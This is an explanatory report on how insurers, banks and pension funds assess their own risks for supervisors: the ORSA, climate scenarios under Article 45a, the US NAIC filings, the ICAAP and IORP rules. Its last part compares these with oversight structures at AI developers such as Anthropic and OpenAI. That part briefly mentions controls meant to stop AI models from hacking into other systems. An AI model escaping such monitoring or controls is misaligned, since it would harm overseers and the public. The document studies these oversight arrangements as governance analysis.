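Insurers fail too rarely for this comparison to settle the question soon. Suppose there are 400 insurers in each group, and 0.5% of those with annual assessments fail each year. Over five years, about ten would fail. If the two-year cycle increased the failure rate by half, about 15 would fail in the other group. A difference of five could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviation of the difference would also be about five. Researchers would learn more by looking at insurers' decisions, such as whether those in one group buy more reinsurance after a bad stress test.

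Individual failures can at least show where an ORSA is vulnerable. Euroins Romania was subject to the ORSA requirement for seven years before Romania's financial regulator, the ASF, withdrew its licence. Insurers don't have to publish their ORSA reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company's assessments contained any warning. But the dispute over Euroins concerned how much it should have set aside for claims, and every ORSA projection starts from that figure.

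Suppose the storm insurer has set aside €100 million too little for existing claims. It believes it has own funds of €160 million but really has €60 million. Even if the correction doesn't raise its SCR, its ratio is 60%, so it was in breach of the law before the storm test began. Its directors could challenge every assumption about the storm and still reach the wrong conclusion.

BaFin found that most German reports paid little attention to technical provisions, usually covering them very briefly. A mistake in the technical provisions can make all of an insurer's stress tests wrong. The actuarial function's regular comparison of claims with past estimates may therefore protect policyholders more than adding another storm scenario to the stress tests.

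An ORSA that works may leave no visible evidence that it did. If a stress test leads an insurer to buy more reinsurance and the insurer then survives a storm, it looks much like one that was never in danger. Its board minutes might show the difference, but only if they record why the board bought the reinsurance.

### The argument over deleting guidelines

In April 2026, EIOPA proposed deleting guidelines, including some on the ORSA, partly on the grounds that insurers already do what the guidelines describe. EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) gives simpler regulation and less administrative work as the aims.

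In its *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe suspects that practice is consistent only because of the guidelines. It warns that this consistency could erode as experienced supervisors leave and their successors forget why things were done a certain way. It also doubts that deleting a guideline always saves work, since insurers may then have to argue with supervisors about what the law means.

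The association made this point about the proposal in general and repeated it for the guidelines on own funds. It didn't comment specifically on the ORSA guidelines, so its response isn't evidence that actuaries consider those particular deletions dangerous.

Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, has similar doubts, even though shortening the guidelines is supposed to benefit its members. Its response, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), supports removing duplication but points out that this won't reduce anyone's work if the legal duty stays the same. The federation worries more about losing explanations of "well-known" practices, which small insurers and newcomers may not know well. It also wants the shorter guidelines to remain clear about how insurers should use the ORSA in strategic decisions.

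That duty is safe because it is in Article 45 of the directive. Details that appear only in the guidelines, such as the record of how the board challenged the assessment, are more exposed. Supervisors have complained repeatedly about missing evidence of challenge, so it is hard to call this practice embedded everywhere. But they found these faults while the guidelines or their preparatory versions were in force, so the guidelines weren't enough to prevent them.

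The consultation closed on 8 July 2026. Supervisors could test the two sides' predictions by reviewing the same insurers' ORSA records before and after any deletions, using the same checklist. They would need to choose the checklist items carefully, because the amended directive starts to apply on the same day as the shorter guidelines. If insurers begin to write more about inflation or pandemics, it will probably be because of the directive, whereas if they stop recording their directors' questions, it would more likely be because of the deleted guidelines.

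## How did climate change enter the assessment?

From January 2027, the directive will have a separate article on climate change, directly after the one on the ORSA. By then, EIOPA will have been encouraging insurers to analyse climate change for more than seven years.

Climate change can hurt an insurer in two ways. Physical risks come from storms, floods and heatwaves, and from slower changes such as rising seas. Transition risks come from the move away from fossil fuels. For example, a carbon tax could reduce the value of steel company bonds that an insurer holds. Mack (2025) explains in *Better Green Than Sorry* that both sides of an insurer's balance sheet are vulnerable, because claims can rise while investments fall.

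### Why the capital rules miss it

The SCR covers only one year's losses, and past losses are a poor guide to future losses when the climate is changing. Suppose the annual chance of a flood rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 30 years. An insurer that used the average for those years as its estimate would put the chance at 1.5%, when it is already 2%. If the trend continues for another 30 years, the chance will be 3%, twice the estimate.

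Damage also doesn't always rise in proportion to the hazard. A three-metre sea wall keeps out a 2.9-metre surge, but a 3.1-metre surge floods the town behind it. EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) points out that rising seas may create flood risk in places that have none today.

Insurers have even less experience of a rapid transition, and none has claims or investment data from an economy going through one. According to EIOPA, keeping warming below 2°C would require cutting emissions by more each year than the world has in any single year of the past century, and leaving 70–80% of proven fossil fuel reserves unused.

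One reasonable argument is that insurers needn't worry much about climate change, because home insurance usually lasts a year and insurers can charge more as storms get worse. AMICE (2021), which represents mutual insurers, argued that climate change is gradual enough for insurers to adjust their premiums, reinsurance and investments along the way.

This works for slow changes, but a sudden carbon tax would leave no time to sell bonds at a good price, and a reinsurer might stop covering a whole coast from one year to the next. An insurer can also protect itself at its customers' expense, by charging more than they can afford or leaving the area. Insurance already covered only an estimated 35% of European losses from extreme weather, according to EIOPA's opinion.

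### From advice to law

In 2019, EIOPA recommended that insurers use their governance and the ORSA to deal with climate risks beyond the SCR's one-year horizon. It then asked national supervisors what insurers were doing. All 30 supervisors in the European Economic Area replied after analysing the 2019 ORSAs of 1,682 insurers, about three-quarters of the total.

Fewer than 13% of these ORSAs referred to climate scenarios. EIOPA treated this as an upper limit because in many countries the figure included reports that discussed climate risk without analysing any scenario. Where supervisors found analysis, 58% of it was purely qualitative, 20% was quantitative and 22% was both.

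Some of the analyses were imaginative. One insurer worked backwards from failure to a scenario that combined four European windstorms in a year, the collapse of a reinsurer and a financial crisis. By the fourth storm, it had no reinsurance left. Another used a high-emissions scenario and raised its estimated losses by 38% for flooding and 82% for coastal flooding. A third considered what would happen to a new product if a newly elected government banned diesel engines in major cities.

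Most of the quantitative work, however, was hard to distinguish from an ordinary storm or flood test. It usually looked one to five years ahead or didn't specify a period, and only a few insurers considered physical damage to their investments. Insurers explained that the effects were uncertain, too many factors were involved, and their ORSAs normally covered only three to five years. Some said that reinsurance made the risk immaterial. EIOPA's opinion warns against concluding this too early, and reinsurance protects an insurer only until the contract ends.

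EIOPA published the opinion in April 2021 and addressed it to supervisors rather than insurers. It sets out what supervisors should expect to find in an ORSA, and lets insurers without experience start with a largely qualitative analysis. EIOPA (2021) also announced that, after two years, it would begin monitoring how supervisors applied the opinion. In September 2021, the European Commission proposed adding climate scenarios to the directive, so insurers had good reason to start preparing.

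Many insurers wanted more practical help. In August 2022, EIOPA published worked examples in its *Application guidance on climate change materiality assessments and climate change scenarios* (2022), mainly to reduce costs for small and medium-sized insurers. The guidance is optional, but Insurance Europe had warned during the consultation, in *Insurers raise concerns about aspects of EIOPA's climate change ORSA guidance* (2022), that it could become a "de facto standard". If supervisors asked insurers to justify every departure from it, the assessment would no longer really be the insurer's own.

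EIOPA's *Feedback statement* (2022), which summarises 22 consultation responses, says that insurers should choose the approach that best represents their business. This only partly answers the objection, because a small insurer may still find it safer to copy the example than to defend its own method.

The European Union adopted the new article, Article 45a, as part of its 2025 amendments. It will apply almost six years after EIOPA's opinion.

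### What Article 45a requires

Every insurer must assess whether it has any material exposure to climate change and demonstrate the result in its ORSA. Under EIOPA's opinion, a risk is material if ignoring it could influence the decisions or judgement of the board and relevant staff. An insurer that finds no material exposure should explain how it reached this conclusion.

An insurer with material exposure must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below 2°C and one in which it goes significantly above 2°C. The first will usually include more transition risk and the second more physical risk, so an insurer could do well in one and badly in the other. EIOPA had preferred a limit of 1.5°C for the cooler scenario, but Article 45a doesn't mention this figure.

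At least every three years, the insurer must analyse how the scenarios would affect its business. For climate change, EIOPA's opinion describes the short term as 5 to 10 years, the medium term as about 30 years and the long term as about 80 years. Nobody can project an insurer's balance sheet precisely over such periods, so EIOPA tells supervisors to expect less precision than in the rest of the ORSA.

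The insurer must also review the scenarios at least every three years, and consider how well its earlier tools and principles performed. This duty is sensible but limited, because an insurer in 2030 can compare recent storm claims or carbon prices with its scenario's assumptions for that year, but can't yet check the assumptions for 2060.

Small and non-complex insurers must assess whether their exposure to climate change is material, but don't have to use scenarios. This saves work for the firms least able to afford climate modelling, although a small insurer covering one stretch of coast may be much more vulnerable than a large one covering a continent.

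The ORSA report goes only to the supervisor, but insurers will have to disclose part of the result in their annual public reports: whether they have material exposure to climate change and, where relevant, whether they have taken any action. Small and non-complex insurers can leave this out in most years, but must publish a full report every three years.

### Two scenarios for one insurer

EIOPA's *Consultation paper on Application guidance on running climate change materiality assessment* (2021) illustrates the method with fictional companies. EIOPA created the non-life company by averaging the figures of real insurers with high exposure to natural catastrophes, then rounding and simplifying the results. The company invests mainly in corporate bonds and wants to sell more property insurance against natural catastrophes.

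The company first describes its business and then lists every way climate change could affect it, large or small. For its investments, it finds that bonds from carbon-intensive companies could lose value and that floods could damage the businesses it lends to. It expects slow changes such as higher average temperatures to matter less. Its offices face little transition risk for now because it recently renovated them to save energy. It then judges each risk by its size, probability and timing, and uses figures to check the first impression.

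The storm insurer from the earlier examples is in a similar position. After today's €40 million storm and a €25 million payment from its reinsurer, its ratio is 138%, above its board's limit of 130%. Suppose it also holds €40 million of bonds in oil, steel and cement companies.

In the cooler scenario, governments suddenly introduce a high carbon tax and these bonds lose 30% of their value, or €12 million. In the hotter scenario, 30 years from now, the same kind of storm costs €60 million. The figures in the table are invented, and the rest of the business is assumed to stay as it is today.

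| | Own funds after the storm (€ million) | SCR (€ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 145 | 105 | 138% |
| Below 2°C: bonds lose €12 million, then today's storm | 133 | 105 | 127% |
| Well above 2°C: storm costs €60 million, same reinsurance | 125 | 105 | 119% |
| Well above 2°C: storm costs €60 million, no reinsurance | 100 | 105 | 95% |

The insurer falls below its 130% limit in both scenarios, for different reasons. It can fix the first problem fairly cheaply by not replacing the bonds when they mature, provided they mature before the tax is introduced. The second problem is harder to fix, because staying at 130% in the hotter scenario takes €36.5 million from the reinsurer instead of €16.5 million, although the storm costs only 50% more.

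These figures are far too rough to set a capital requirement, but they are good enough to give a board reason to reconsider selling more policies on the coast, especially if the plan assumes that reinsurance will always be available.

Some respondents to EIOPA's consultation doubted that boards, which plan only three to five years ahead, would use such results. EIOPA accepted that the two horizons are hard to reconcile and said the ORSA might need a new approach for climate risk. But some decisions have consequences that outlast the business plan. For example, an insurer that spends five years building up its business on the coast may find it difficult to leave.

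### What changed by 2024

EIOPA checked on progress in 2024 and reported in July 2025 that most insurers in the exercise now included climate risk in their ORSAs and covered both physical and transition risks (EIOPA, 2025). EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) adds that most of them used climate scenarios and many had quantitative analyses. A growing number linked their results to specific management actions. Many took their scenarios from international bodies such as the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors.

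The statement gives no percentages for these steps, so it doesn't show exactly how much had changed since the 2019 ORSAs. The samples also differ. The insurers in the new exercise had about 85% of the market but made up only about 26% of all insurers, so the exercise mostly covered large firms.

If "most" means just over half, and no insurer outside the sample used climate scenarios, then about 13% of all insurers used them, roughly the same as the upper limit for 2019. The true share is probably higher. Large insurers have clearly made progress, since the earlier review also covered more than 80% of the market, but the exercise provides little evidence about small ones.

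EIOPA's most worrying finding is that countries with comparable exposures sometimes reached different conclusions about whether climate risk was material. This materiality assessment determines whether an insurer has to go any further. EIOPA suspects that insurers use different thresholds, methods or levels of ambition.

A small difference in the materiality threshold can determine whether an insurer has to analyse the scenarios. The storm insurer's €12 million loss on bonds is 7.5% of its €160 million of own funds. It has to do the analysis if it treats any loss above 5% as material, but a competitor with the same bonds and a 10% threshold could skip it. Public disclosure from 2027 should make such differences easier to notice.

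Insurers also complained that they lacked reliable, detailed data, which led some to simplify their analyses or rely on qualitative assumptions. Many still struggled to look beyond the usual ORSA horizon, and in some parts of the market the results had little influence on strategy or capital planning. Supervisors' expertise varied between countries, and EIOPA planned workshops where they could compare methods.

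### When the scenarios are too mild

Shared scenarios save insurers work and make their results easier to compare, but if a popular scenario is wrong, many insurers will make the same mistake. Critics think the common climate scenarios understate the damage from high levels of warming. Estimates of that damage depend heavily on how a model extends past observations to temperatures nobody has experienced.

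Suppose storm losses are 10% higher after 1°C of warming. At 3°C, they will be 30% higher if they rise in proportion to warming, or 90% higher if they rise with the square of warming. Both models give the same answer for 1°C, and neither includes an abrupt change such as the failure of a sea wall.

One reply is that the scenarios are tests rather than forecasts. EIOPA describes them as "what if" exercises for checking whether a strategy is robust, and lets insurers develop their own. This is a fair defence of using scenarios, but it is weaker when the scenarios are mild, because a board that sees a small loss in the hotter one will probably conclude that the strategy is robust.

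Draft British rules went further. According to The European Actuary's *Climate scenario analysis* (2025), insurers would have to understand the main sources of uncertainty and, where appropriate, test how much their results depend on the choice of model. They would also use reverse stress tests to find out what kind of climate scenario would put them out of business.

Such a test is useful here because it doesn't start from an estimate of the damage. The storm insurer's threshold without reinsurance was €55 million, 38% more than today's storm costs. Its directors can see that this margin is small without knowing which damage model is right.

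### Applying the method to AI

Parts of the climate method could work for AI developers. With a materiality test, a developer could set aside risks that its models clearly don't pose and spend more time on the rest. EIOPA's experience suggests that a supervisor should set the threshold, or at least compare the ones developers choose.

The climate scenarios would be harder to copy for AI. A legislator can define two climate scenarios by a single number, the rise in global temperature, because climate scientists have spent decades working out what different temperatures would mean for rainfall, storms and the sea. AI has no equivalent number, and experts disagree about which disasters are plausible and how likely they are.

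Insurers also had years to learn under optional guidance because the worst effects of climate change were still decades away. Almost six years separate EIOPA's opinion from the date Article 45a applies, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. If a supervisor waited that long for methods to mature, the models it was worried about could already be in use.

Article 45a also covers only the risks that climate change poses to the insurer. Mack points out that insurers make climate change worse when they finance or insure high-carbon projects, which increases future losses for themselves and other insurers. Article 45a doesn't require insurers to estimate this contribution, but an AI developer would most need to assess how much it adds to the risks from AI.

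## Where else must firms assess their own risks for a supervisor?

Insurers in many other countries must carry out an ORSA, and banks and occupational pension funds in the EU have similar duties. These regimes differ mainly in how closely they tie the assessment to a capital requirement. Bank supervisors use the assessment to set a capital requirement, while insurance supervisors mostly keep the ORSA separate from it. Pension funds have no capital requirement like the SCR.

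### The global standard

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, publishes the Insurance Core Principles, a set of standards for national supervisors. Under one standard in Insurance Core Principle 16, which covers risk management, supervisors should require insurers to perform an ORSA regularly, to assess whether their risk management is adequate and whether they are solvent now and likely to stay so. Under two others, the ORSA should look further ahead than the capital rules do, and the supervisor should review it and make the insurer fix any weaknesses. None of these three standards turns the ORSA's result into a capital requirement.

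The IAIS can't force its members to comply with its standards. Its *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024) found that 64% of the 67 authorities reviewed fully met the standard on requiring an ORSA, and 28% didn't meet it at all. Several of that 28% neither required insurers to do an ORSA nor said they expected it.

The true share without an ORSA may be higher, because fewer than half of the association's members took part and supervisors with weak rules may have been less likely to volunteer. The review also relied on supervisors' own answers, which other supervisors then checked in a desk-based review, so it has some of the same weaknesses as an ORSA.

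According to the IAIS, most if not all of the participating jurisdictions had risk-based capital rules. Many countries have therefore had capital rules without an ORSA, but there is very little experience of an ORSA without capital rules, so we can't tell from insurance how well one would work alone.

Supervisors also differ in what they ask for. Most want insurers to look three to five years ahead, but one in Western Europe requires insurers that sell long-term guarantees to look 10 to 15 years ahead. A supervisor in Asia-Oceania makes every insurer run a reverse stress test, which many insurers elsewhere don't do.

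Canada ties the ORSA to capital a little more closely than the EU does. Canadian insurers use it to set their own internal capital targets. If an insurer falls below its target, the supervisor expects to hear from it quickly, and the insurer has to explain the shortfall.

### The American version

In the United States, the states supervise insurers. Their regulators work together in the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model laws for the states to enact. The American ORSA comes from Model Act 505, NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012).

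Smaller insurers are exempt. North Carolina General Assembly's *Exemption*, the state law that enacts this part of the model, exempts an insurer if it collects less than $500 million in premiums a year and its group collects less than $1 billion. An independent insurer with premiums of $450 million doesn't have to do an ORSA, but the same company would have to take part in one if it belonged to a group with premiums of $3 billion.

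A US state can still demand an ORSA from an exempt insurer, for example if the insurer's risks are growing quickly or its capital has fallen below a certain level. In the EU, a finding in an ORSA can occasionally lead to a capital add-on.

An insurer must carry out the assessment at least once a year and send its regulator a summary report. The NAIC's ORSA Guidance Manual, which NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Implementation (E) Subgroup* (2026) reproduces with draft changes, divides this report into three sections:

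- In Section 1, the insurer describes how it manages risk, including how much risk it is willing to take.
- In Section 2, it assesses each main risk in normal and stressed conditions, and describes what it does to limit the risk.
- In Section 3, it compares the capital the whole group needs with the capital it has, now and over the period of its business plan.

An insurer that belongs to a group files its report with the group's "lead state", and the state where the insurer is based can ask for a copy. State law keeps the report confidential.

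The chief risk officer or another responsible executive must sign the report and attest, to the best of their knowledge, that the insurer uses the process it describes and that the board or one of its committees has received a copy. The executive doesn't have to attest that the estimates are right. One respondent to a 2025 NAIC survey complained that companies had recently been leaving this attestation out.

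The capital figure in Section 3 isn't a legal minimum, which American regulators set with a separate formula called risk-based capital. The formula's purpose is to identify insurers that may be weakly capitalised, according to NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee* (2026). A good ORSA can still benefit an insurer, because regulators may examine the company less closely if they find that its risk management suits its risks.

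### What regulators and insurers think of the filings

The 2025 survey received 25 responses from insurers, trade associations, regulators and NAIC staff. The NAIC published the comments without names, but it is often clear whether industry or regulators wrote them. They are complaints from people who chose to respond, so they don't show how common each problem is.

One regulator received reports with too little detail and found that some insurers had removed a lot of information because the manual asked for a "high-level summary". Another saw the most variation in Section 2, where some insurers described each risk in full and others wrote little more than its name. A third often saw companies treat the capital level at which regulators would intervene as the amount they needed. European insurers that relied too heavily on the standard formula made a similar mistake.

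Insurers had the opposite complaint. According to one respondent, health insurers' reports range from a few pages to more than 500, and the length doesn't always match the size or complexity of the business. Regulators rarely let a company remove something it has included before, so the reports keep growing. Another respondent objected to requests for detailed breakdowns that the company doesn't use to manage its own risks, and thought these requests made the ORSA less of the company's own assessment.

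Both sides may be right. A regulator with a five-page report needs more information, and one with a 500-page report may have trouble finding what matters. But each item that regulators add to the requirements makes the reports easier to compare and slightly less a reflection of the insurer's own judgment.

In July 2026, two NAIC groups made this trade when they adopted a revised manual. Insurers should now summarise how much each main risk contributes to the capital they need. The life insurers' trade association had concerns about this. Mike Yanacheak, the Iowa regulator who co-chairs one of the groups, pointed out that insurers can still use their own measure of capital.

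The NAIC also arranged for regulators from six states to meet in August 2026 and evaluate one another's reviews of ORSAs. This is a good idea, since a thorough report is of little use if the regulator reading it doesn't know what to look for.

### Banks

Banks had a similar duty before insurers did. International bank supervisors introduced the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) in 2004 as part of the Basel II rules. In its ICAAP, a bank estimates how much capital it needs for all its material risks, including those that the common minimum requirement leaves out. One of these is the risk that rising interest rates will reduce the value of its fixed-rate loans and increase what it pays depositors.

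The supervisor then reviews the ICAAP together with its own findings and sets a capital requirement for that bank. The European Central Bank does this routinely for the large euro-area banks it supervises directly. Insurance supervisors, by contrast, rarely impose capital add-ons.

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, meaning its loans and investments adjusted for how risky they are. The common minimum is 8% of this, or €800 million. The bank estimates in its ICAAP that it needs another €100 million for interest rate risk. The supervisor compares the bank with its peers, decides that €150 million would be more realistic, and raises the requirement to €950 million. (Banks also have to hold various buffers on top, which this example ignores.)

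A bank can't ignore its ICAAP as easily as an insurer can ignore its ORSA, because the supervisor's review ends with a capital requirement that the bank must meet. But the bank also has more reason to understate its risks. If it could persuade the supervisor to accept its own estimate, it would need €50 million less capital.

The supervisor therefore needs a way to check the bank's figure. It can do this for interest rate risk, because many banks make similar loans and it can calculate what a two-percentage-point rise in rates would do to each of them. For a risk that nobody knows how to measure, the supervisor would have little basis for choosing €150 million over €100 million, and the bank would know this.

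### Pension funds without an SCR

An occupational pension fund manages retirement savings for the employees of one or more employers. Article 28 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/2341* (2016) requires these funds to carry out an "own-risk assessment" at least every three years, and without delay after a significant change in their risks. If the change affects only one of a fund's pension schemes, the fund can reassess that scheme alone.

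EU law has no equivalent of the SCR for these funds. In the directive's recitals, the European Parliament and Council reject a "one-size-fits-all" approach because countries organise and regulate their funds differently.

The funds must have enough assets to cover their technical provisions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive. Funds that themselves guarantee benefits must also hold a buffer, which they calculate with a fairly simple formula rather than by estimating a one-in-200-year loss. Countries calculate technical provisions differently, so two funds that both report full coverage may not be equally safe.

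Solvency would in any case be a poor measure of the harm a pension fund can do. Suppose a fund invests €200 million and promises its members only whatever the investments are worth. If the investments lose 30% of their value, the fund has €140 million and owes its members €140 million. It is as solvent as before, but its members have lost €60 million.

An assessment modelled closely on the ORSA could miss this loss. Article 28 requires the fund to assess the risks to its members' pensions directly. This is becoming more important because, as EIOPA's *Technical Advice for the Review of the IORP II Directive* (2023) points out, members increasingly bear the risks and costs themselves. The duty also makes pension funds a better precedent than insurers for AI developers, whose solvency is an even worse indicator of the harm they could cause.

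### What a pension fund must assess

Other funds promise a fixed pension. Suppose one has technical provisions of €500 million but assets of only €480 million, and the employer has agreed to pay in an extra €4 million a year for five years. The fund must assess its overall funding needs and describe this recovery plan.

The fund must also assess what protects the pensions if something goes wrong, such as support from the employer, insurance or a national protection scheme. In this case, it must check whether the employer can afford the €20 million. If the employer goes bankrupt and nobody else helps, the fund has 96% of what it needs. If its investments also lose 10% of their value, it has €432 million, or 86%.

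The fund must then consider what would happen to its members, including how far it could cut their pensions, under what conditions, and who would decide. If it shared the shortfall equally, someone expecting €1,000 a month would get €864. An insurer's ORSA doesn't have to include a figure like this.

The fund must also assess its operational risks and the effectiveness of its risk management, describe its methods, and explain how it uses the assessment in its decisions. Like an insurer, it must take the results into account in its strategy. Much of the work can be qualitative, and Article 28 sets no standard such as a 99.5% confidence level. Two funds could therefore rate the same employer support as "strong" and "adequate", with no way to tell which was right.

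The directive also deals with a conflict of interest that most insurers don't have. A fund that outsources key functions to the employer must explain how it prevents conflicts. In the example, the person judging whether the employer can afford €20 million might work for the employer.

Article 28 requires a fund to assess new or emerging risks, including those from climate change, "where environmental, social and governance factors are considered in investment decisions". A fund that ignores climate change when it invests can apparently leave this out, although it may be the fund that most needs it. The fund still has a general duty to identify its short-term and long-term risks. But a duty to assess a risk should not depend on whether the firm already takes that risk seriously, and under the new climate rules for insurers it does not.

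### How pension supervisors use the assessment

Article 28 requires a fund to carry out and document the assessment, but not to send it to anyone. Supervisors can obtain it whenever they need it. EIOPA's *Opinion on the use of governance and risk assessment documents* (2019) accepts both regular submission and requests for a particular purpose, such as preparing an inspection. It suggests that supervisors could start with the riskiest or most complex funds.

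EIOPA wants supervisors to decide in advance which information they will use and how. Otherwise, they could easily collect hundreds of documents and not use them. EIOPA also wants supervisors to check that the information is complete, consistent and up to date, and to obtain the fund's policy for carrying out the assessment.

EIOPA suggests a simple traffic-light system that shows how each risk has changed since the last assessment and how it may change in future. For example, the risk that the employer can't pay might go from green to red after the employer loses its largest customer. The system compares a fund with its own past, so it works even if funds measure their risks differently. But a fund that has always underestimated a risk can stay green.

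A supervisor that finds a fund's assessment poor can ask questions, inspect the fund and require improvements, but it can't impose a capital add-on as it could under Solvency II. In serious cases, it can restrict or prohibit the fund's activities, but the directive covering these funds requires it to give the fund detailed reasons and notify EIOPA.

When a fund promises fixed pensions, a shortfall in its assets still gives the supervisor a clear reason to act. A fund that promises only the value of its investments can't have such a shortfall, so its supervisor relies much more on judgement. The second kind of fund is the closest precedent in finance for a self-assessment without a capital measure.

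There seems to be much less public evidence about the quality of these assessments than about the quality of ORSAs. Member states had until January 2019 to adopt the rules, so a fund on a three-year cycle has probably done only two or three assessments. EIOPA planned to look at supervisors' practices two years after its opinion. In its 2023 advice, EIOPA recommended that supervisors also assess whether funds are operationally viable, and that the EU strengthen the rules on conflicts of interest, partly because most funds outsource their work. These recommendations don't show whether the assessments were good. By August 2026, the European Parliament and Council hadn't amended the directive to follow them.

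Even good results might not carry over to other industries. Many pension funds have no shareholders who would profit from hiding a risk, although an employer may want to keep its contributions low. A company racing its competitors to sell a product has a much stronger reason to write a reassuring assessment.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Frequency | Recipient | Link to capital | Consequence of a poor assessment |
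|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in the euro area (ICAAP) | At least yearly | Bank supervisor | Supervisor routinely sets a requirement for each bank | Higher requirement, or orders to improve |
| EU insurers (ORSA) | Usually yearly, and after a significant change | National supervisor | Separate from the SCR, but findings can lead to an add-on | Orders to improve; rarely, an add-on |
| US insurers (ORSA) | Yearly | Lead state; home state on request | Separate from the legal minimum | More questions and closer examination |
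| EU pension funds (own-risk assessment) | At least every three years, and after a significant change | Supervisor, regularly or on request | No SCR, but funding rules apply | Questions, inspections and orders to improve; restrictions in serious cases |

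## Who does the work of these functions at AI developers?

AI developers also have people who assess catastrophic risk, but each company mostly decides who they are and how much power they have. At Anthropic, one officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, while OpenAI has a committee that advises the company's leaders.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary safety framework. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, a Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, and monitors whether the work gets enough resources.

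Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report, and the company asks other employees to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send the report, the internal criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the directors.

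The board therefore usually receives the report after the decision. But if the company relies heavily on the argument that its own models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. An extra check is sensible here because every developer could use the same argument at the same time.

On paper, the officer has more power than an insurer's head of risk, who can only advise. If a release needs the officer's approval, the officer should be able to stop it. However, the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not specifically protect an officer who refuses approval from being dismissed.

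Sharing the decision can also bias the officer's later assessment of it. Suppose the officer approves the internal use of a new model in March. In June, the next Risk Report has to cover whether that decision still looks reasonable, and the officer has a personal reason to conclude that it does.

Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing names two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies must convince a regulator that a product is safe before selling it.

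The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In August 2026, one of the Trust's four members left to become Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Overseers who may later work for the company's managers are less clearly independent of them, though this move doesn't show that he was a lenient trustee.

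Anthropic has shown that it is willing to hold back products. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay in November. The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can decide when to end it.

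### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's arrangement is closer to an insurer's. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The framework rules out releasing a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, but the leadership decides whether the reduction is sufficient.

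The framework dates from April 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported at the time that the framework didn't identify the group's members, whereas an insurer has to tell its supervisor who is responsible for each key function. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the board committee at that point, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had left it.

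In July 2026, OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. CTech reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change, saying it would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development.

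Brockman's argument has some merit, because a safety specialist who works with the people building a model may learn about a problem months before a separate team would. But the specialist may also share their deadlines and boss.

A bigger worry is that, as The Next Web points out, no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Suppose the cyber specialists find that a model can break into poorly protected companies, and the biologists find that it can design a dangerous organism but that its users would struggle to get the materials. Each team might consider its own risk manageable, but someone who read both results would ask whether the model could break into a company that sells the materials.

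The Safety Advisory Group could still make this connection, since its members come from across the company. OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August, weeks after splitting up the team, because of the model's cyber capabilities, so it can evidently still act on a warning. But outsiders can't tell whether the new arrangement worked or a few senior people happened to notice the risk, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made the decision.

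### What outside rules ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed, comes closest to requiring a risk function. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), Commitment 8 of the Code requires a developer to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for oversight. The developer can choose whether employees or outsiders do the work, and how to organise it.

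California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes as documenting the company's technical and organisational protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The document is also the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI must have under the EU Code. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company stressed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new laws therefore appear to have led OpenAI to explain its existing roles more than to create new ones.

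SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Business Standard. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on thezvi's figure of $16.8 billion for the quarter.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, covers more of what Solvency II requires but is voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft isn't among the six companies, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agrees to have four layers of protection:

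- controls that monitor models during training and after release, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the controls.

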